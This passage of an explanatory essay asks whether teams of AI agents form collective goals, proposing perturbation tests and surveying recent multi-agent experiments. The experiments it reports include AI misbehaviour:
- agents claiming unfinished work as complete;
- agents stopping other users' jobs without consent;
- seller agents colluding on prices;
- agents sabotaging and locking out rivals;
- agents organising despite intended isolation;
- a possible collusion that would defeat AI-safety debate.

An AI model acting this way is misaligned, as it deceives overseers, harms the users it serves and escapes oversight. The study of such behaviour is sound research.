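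| Change | Expected result if 200 is a balance of forces | Expected result if the pair holds 200 as a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the first agent twice as many edits | The program settles at a faster time, perhaps near 167 | The program returns to 200 |
| Replace the second agent with a model that has different preferences | The program settles wherever the new pair's efforts cancel | The new pair works towards 200 |
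| Move the program to a slower server | The program settles at a slower time | The agents find savings until it returns to 200 |
| Ban clever code in the busiest function | The program stays slower | The agents find another method, such as storing common answers |

The figure of 167 is (2 × 100 + 300) ÷ 3, the same arithmetic as in the heater example but with the first agent pulling twice as hard. Real agents would not be so regular, so the direction of the change matters more than the exact number.

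Each change rules out a different explanation. Changing how much influence each agent has tests whether the result depends on the balance between them. Replacing a member tests whether the goal depends on one model's particular behavior. The last two changes come closest to the definition by Kenton and colleagues, because they alter what the agents' actions achieve. The ban is a harder test than the slower server, because the pair cannot succeed just by doing more of what it did before.

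A pair that passes all four may still be two agents keeping a bargain. The engineer can check by removing the members' own reasons for the agreement, using the method that separated the cheese from the right-hand square. The engineer tells the first agent that its user no longer cares about speed, then slows the server. The first agent now has no interest of its own in speed, and the second has always preferred plain code. If the pair still works to get back to 200, neither member's original aim explains the effort. If it lets the program slow down, the agreement was probably a bargain that lasted only while both sides gained from it.

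Failure also has more than one explanation. The agents may be unable to reach 200 on the slower server, so the engineer should first check that they can do it when asked directly. Language models behave differently from run to run, so the engineer needs many runs and a measure of how much the response time varies when nobody interferes. Some teams may never settle. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models describe stable outcomes and do not capture agents whose strategies cycle, as the coding agents' did when they kept undoing each other's edits.

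The engineer should also find out which part does the correcting. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, distinguish a system that compares its own anticipated state with what actually happens from one that only appears to an observer to do so. A bacterium, for instance, swims towards sugar but turns back when the concentration becomes harmful. In the heated room, each device responds to the distance from its own setting, and nothing responds to the distance from 21 until someone adds the controller. If an AI team has a coordinator that compares every result with 200 and orders corrections, the coordinator may be the only agent with that goal. Removing the coordinator would show whether the others can take over. If they can't, the whole team may still have had the goal, since a person can also lose the ability to pursue a goal after damage to one part of the brain.

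Developers sometimes want AI systems that work together not to act as a single agent. In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. Jørgensen and colleagues warn that the method could break down if the debaters colluded and in effect became one agent with a different objective. To test for this, a developer could change one debater's rewards and see whether the other compensates in a way that protects an outcome neither is supposed to pursue.

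### Where the boundary and the candidate goal matter

Agency depends partly on where the system's boundary is drawn, and this test does not remove that dependence. Suppose the engineer notices that the program has become too fast and cuts the first agent's edits back to the old limit, which returns the response time to 200. A system that includes the engineer has passed the test, but the two agents alone have not. The shared file raises the same question. If it counts as part of the team, then a new member that reads "200" and acts on it is evidence that the team kept its goal. If the file counts as part of the surroundings, the new member is just following an outside instruction. The engineer has to choose the boundary before making any changes, and report whether a different choice would reverse the result.

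The candidate goal needs to be stated just as carefully. Whether the goal is "respond in exactly 200 milliseconds" or "respond in 200 or less", the agents would speed up the program on a slow server. But if a faster server cut the response time to 120 milliseconds, a pair with the first goal would simplify the code until it took 200, while a pair with the second could leave it alone.

A third candidate is "pursue whatever target is in the file". To test it, the engineer can secretly change the 200 in the file to 250. If the agents notice that this isn't what they agreed and restore the old figure, the agreement influences them independently of that line of text. If they work towards 250 without comment, the team may still pursue goals very effectively, but anyone who can edit the file can choose its goals.

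## What teams of AI agents have been observed to do

Most experiments on teams of language models measure how well the teams perform, not whether they would defend an agreed target if someone tampered with it. The results can still help to answer three questions about system-level agency:

1. Did the collective do something that a comparable single agent could not?
2. Did it pursue a goal that nobody had given to any of its members?
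3. Did the members negotiate that goal, and keep to it when it cost them something?

The best evidence would be a team for which all three answers were yes.

### Pairs of coding agents

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, each agent had to add a different feature to its own copy of the same program, and the two could message each other at any time. The features were compatible, but adding both usually meant changing overlapping code. The researchers merged the two agents' changes and tested both features. For comparison, they also asked one agent to add both features.

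Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The models are from 2025, so the size of the gap is probably out of date.

Pairs of agents that could exchange messages did no better than pairs that could not. The messages reduced conflicting edits, especially when an agent began by sending a plan. But the agents mostly discussed who would edit which lines, and said too little about what the code should do. One pair kept to separate lines as agreed, but never discussed the values that their code should use.

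Some agents also broke their promises. One said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported the work as finished, but the check was missing from the merged program. The researchers reviewed 50 failures by hand and attributed 32% to broken or uncheckable commitments and another 42% to agents ignoring work their partners had announced.

In a few successful runs, the agents did negotiate. One agent would propose complete alternatives for dividing the work and let the other choose. These agreements were about how to carry out tasks the researchers had assigned, so they are evidence that the agents acted jointly, but not that they formed a new goal.

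### Jobs that suit a swarm

In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and chose where to look. They found 266 flaws, while agents that each searched an assigned part of the code without communicating found 21.

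The comparison makes the swarm look better than it was, because the swarm used 27 million tokens while the independent agents used 6.5 million, and about half of the swarm's findings came from code that the independent agents were not told to search. In the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. But they had only 12 findings in common, and agents in the swarm built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The swarm did divide the labour, but the goal of finding flaws was not its own, because it was in every agent's prompt.

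Agents can also divide work in a way that makes a team less of a whole. Anthropic had swarms of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game, and all the swarms produced bad games. In the largest swarms, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared program and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, mainly because they kept out of one another's files. In Lewin's terms, they avoided conflict by becoming less interdependent. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their work.

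Most groups did badly when they had to pool what they knew. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, and facts that only one agent knew favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose the better option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose it about 85% of the time, and groups of other models chose it 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance.

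Large teams of agents have nevertheless done remarkable work. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions that a large number of agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Researchers would have to give a single agent the same resources to find out how much the teamwork contributed.

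### Agents that serve different users

In Paliskara and colleagues' own experiments, each agent worked for a different user and was not told to pursue a common goal. The users shared a limited resource, such as a computing budget, a queue for merging code before a deadline, or a clinic's calendar. The researchers compared each team with a coordinator, a single agent that received every user's request. The table shows the results as percentages of the best possible outcome, for teams that could exchange messages.

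| What the users shared | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, users shared a group order or booking, and one of them made a special request. The coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as the teams did.

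Many agents did nothing with the computing budget. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A group can therefore do better because one member overrides the others, so a good collective result is not evidence that the members agreed on anything.

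Adding a team leader helped, and when the researchers told the leader to rank jobs by value, Claude teams serving four or eight users did better than the coordinator. In the merge queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader if they all knew the order of priority. This suggests they had mainly lacked a common ranking, which the researchers supplied.

Messages did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams that could communicate only through the calendar and shared patient notes succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for teams that could also send messages. With group orders, the agent that placed the order nearly always received the special request, but often only after committing to the order. The researchers then reran failed cases and blocked agents from checking out until they had read their messages. Opus 5 teams kept the request in 73% of these reruns, compared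 with 46% of reruns without the block.

### A medical program that nobody checked

A team can appear to have different goals from its members. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. These goals conflicted because treating a patient cost $4,000 and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of them, which would cost $108,000, or $1,080 per test patient, even if the program treated no one else.

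In some runs one agent wrote the whole program, and in others a manager divided it into eight parts for eight coders, all running on the same model. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview and about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Judging from the transcripts, the teams seem to have behaved this way because nobody took responsibility for the program as a whole. This is a simpler explanation than that they cared more about money than a single agent did. Coders in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients, or to fix the problem once they found it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why people in a crowd may fail to help in an emergency.

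Across all the models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams' programs. The difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. A hidden goal of saving money would therefore add little to the explanation.

This evidence has some weaknesses. The model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, although it had to support its labels with quotations. In another task, where agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Mythos Preview also had the smallest gap in that task, at 3 points, so a model's result on one task poorly predicts how its teams will do on another.

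Group chats and mutual review did not reliably improve safety. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification plus one coder with the authority to fix anything that made the whole program unsafe. That coder corrects the whole system, as the controller does in the heated room.

### A convention among a thousand agents

Groups of agents can also reach agreements that nobody asked for. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) randomly gave each agent one of two meaningless options. They then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it the other agents' current choices and asked it to choose again. The researchers didn't tell the agents to agree or reward them for agreeing, but groups running on the more capable models still settled on one option.

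Let *m* be the share of agents that favour option A minus the share that favour option B. For nearly all the models, the probability that the next agent chooses A is close to:

*P* = ½[1 + tanh(*βm*)]

The number *β*, called the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If 60% of the group favours A, *m* is 0.2. With *β* = 1, the next agent chooses A about 60% of the time. With *β* = 3.75, it does so about 82% of the time, and the majority quickly grows.

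A group reaches full agreement quickly only if *β* is greater than about half the natural logarithm of the group's size. This threshold is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, *β* also falls as the group grows. The researchers estimated that agreement becomes impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which like the others is now an old model, was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

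The same equation describes how atoms line up in a magnet. It predicts that if someone switched most of the agents from A to B, the rest would soon follow, whereas a group with the goal of choosing A would try to switch the agents back. The agreement is therefore a convention, like driving on the left, and the group has no preference between the two options.

The study drew wider attention in August 2026, after *Science Advances* published it. De Marzo said in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) that the study did not show that agents could work together on complex tasks. De Marzo also warned that individually well-aligned agents could settle into a harmful state through conformity alone.

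### Sellers that keep prices high

Collusion requires more than a convention, because each member has something to gain from it. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers with the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. Sellers can win customers by undercutting one another, so competition should push prices towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without any direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

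No seller had instructions to keep prices high for the whole group. But high prices increased the profit that each seller was already pursuing, so explaining them doesn't require a group goal. A seller that could earn more by undercutting the others would have a reason to leave the cartel. If sellers kept to the minimum price after their own users had stopped caring about profit, that would be better evidence of a group goal.

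### A contest whose losers gave way

Another experiment by Anthropic comes closer to showing agents negotiate a goal that requires them to give something up. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcing the others out or did not end. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had already locked out the others.

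In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest to see which programming language performed best, though nobody had told them to find this out. In one run, the agent using Rust won, and the other two followed the rule the agents had negotiated among themselves and gave up the tasks their users had set.

There are still good reasons to doubt that the three had become one agent. The Rust agent expected to win and warned itself not to appear to be choosing a measure that favored it, so it was using the contest to pursue its original goal. The losers may have given way because their training had taught them to back down in a dispute. Conceding once also doesn't show that they were pursuing a shared goal. If a new release made one of the other languages faster, a group that wanted the best performance would reconsider its choice, while agents that only wanted to end the dispute would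 not.

Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents organised joint projects in July 2026, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. He also reports that some agents risked their own tasks for the group.

A sacrifice is evidence that a member values something besides its own task. It might value the other members or a shared project, even if the group is not an agent.

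### Goals and memory in the AI Village

A team that pursues a goal for weeks needs some way to remember it. The AI Village, a project by the research initiative AI Digest, is a long-running example of such a team. Its 27 agents work for eight hours a day, each with its own computer, and communicate by group chat, email and shared documents. Kozobarich (2026) followed the project as an outside observer and, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes it as a field site, not a controlled experiment.

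The agents have worked on goals such as opening online shops and reducing global poverty, each for one to three weeks. Every few weeks, each agent can choose its own goals. One, for example, built a program to fetch NASA's picture of the day. This is some evidence that individual agents can pick projects, but not that the Village can pick one as a group.

After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and it summarises the file when it gets too long. This process tends to preserve conclusions better than doubts. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote of its own situation, "I will act as though the compression is lossless." An agent may later read that it has already checked a document, with no record of how carefully, and other agents may then rely on the claim.

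The agents also write a lot that nobody uses. They produce guides for newcomers without telling newcomers where to find them, and they record lessons that they later have to relearn. Kozobarich compares this with a simulation called TerraLingua, in which written records helped stabilise shared knowledge only when later agents read and reworked them. The Village has a large archive, but little of it seems to guide later decisions in the way List and Pettit expect of a group agent.

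### When copies of one model act alike

Another explanation for much collective behaviour is that copies of one model act alike because they share the same training. What looks like a group decision may be the same decision made separately by each agent. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at once, 18 of them named a code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents independently called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

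Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, studied this effect in agents that could not interact. Nine agents each had one job and one chance left to submit it. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. All nine agents received the same prompt, which included a record that A was working again after a failure, and none could see the others' choices. If seven agents had chosen A and two had chosen B, the servers would have completed eight jobs. With four of the five models, nearly every agent chose A, so the servers completed only about six.

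The researchers then put a random number in each prompt, without instructions about what to do with it. In some groups all nine agents had the same number, and in others each had a different one. The table gives the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different number for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
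| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Overall, Sol agents chose A about equally often whether everyone in a group had the same number (160 times out of 216) or different numbers (158 times). But when all nine agents had the same number, they tended to choose the same server. Different numbers led some to choose A and others B, which looks like a division of labour even though the agents had no contact. The varied personas in Riedl's guessing game may have helped in a similar way.

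The researchers could predict the average number of completed jobs from how often a model chose each server in response to a given prompt. Where the choices varied, the predictions were off by only 0.056 jobs on average. This strongly supports Rupert's view that the members' dispositions can explain what a group does.

Agents that react identically can look as if they are following a plan. In another version, groups of 16 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups, every agent first chose A. The ten that A rejected then all switched to B, and the eight still waiting after that all went back to A. The agents affected one another through the totals, but the group had no plan and, like the crowds that List discussed, no organisation for making one.

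### Mixed models, no messages and equal computing

Building a team from different models helps separate the effects of shared training from those of interaction. If its members still converge, identical training cannot be the whole explanation. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* reports tests in which agents scored options over five rounds. In most set-ups, the variance between their scores fell to about half its initial value or less. The agents also converged in 16 set-ups with mixed models, which suggests that interaction matters. However, models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, so mixing them does not remove every shared influence.

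*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) compared groups of different models with groups of copies of Llama 3.3 70B as they discussed projects such as a food-delivery app. The agents' profiles had an average similarity of 0.56 in mixed groups and 0.85 in groups of copies, where 1 means identical behaviour. But the similarity in mixed groups rose to 0.77 when the agents saw one another's real model names, and to 0.89 when they had no system prompt. Both training and context therefore affect how similarly agents behave.

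*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction (2026)* suggests that similar models may score higher on cooperation partly because they behave alike, for example by bidding the same amount in a game about dividing a dollar. If two players each ask for half, they look cooperative even if neither has thought about the other.

Researchers can also cut communication and leave everything else the same. If the behaviour continues, the messages did not cause it. In El Kandoussi's experiment, 64.3% of messages in mixed groups showed at least one of five traits, such as leading or agreeing, compared with 4.2% when agents worked alone. Part of this difference was inevitable, since a lone agent has nobody to lead or agree with. Researchers have to block indirect communication too. The colluding sellers did not need a private channel because they could see one another's prices,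 and the silent agents in the clinic could still read shared notes.

Finally, researchers can give a single agent the same amount of computing as the whole team. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy (2026)* argues that a team should have to beat the best single agent with the same total computing, including what is used for communication. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users? (2026)* describes a way to make this comparison that counts every token the agents generate, including hidden reasoning and messages to one another.

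It is hard to give a single agent and a team equal budgets. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning (2026)* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions that require several steps of reasoning. With the smallest budget, 100 thinking tokens, a chain of agents got 46.2% right and a single agent got 33.3%. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent led by 55.1% to 50.7%. The chain may have done better at the smallest budget because it did more of its thinking in the answer, as it wrote 527 visible words there compared with the single agent's 138.

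The title of Kim, Gu and colleagues' 2026 paper, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, suggests that stronger models may also gain less from working in teams. Paliskara and colleagues cite related work by the same group, in which coordination reduced accuracy on tasks with sequential steps.

All three comparisons would help explain the contest between the Mythos 5 agents. Models from three different companies might never have agreed to it. Agents that could not exchange messages might have backed down after noticing one another's edits. A single agent with all three instructions and the same total computing power might have tested the three languages and kept the best one. That last result would be evidence against the group having a new ability, but it would also mean that three agents with incompatible instructions had chosen as one agent would.
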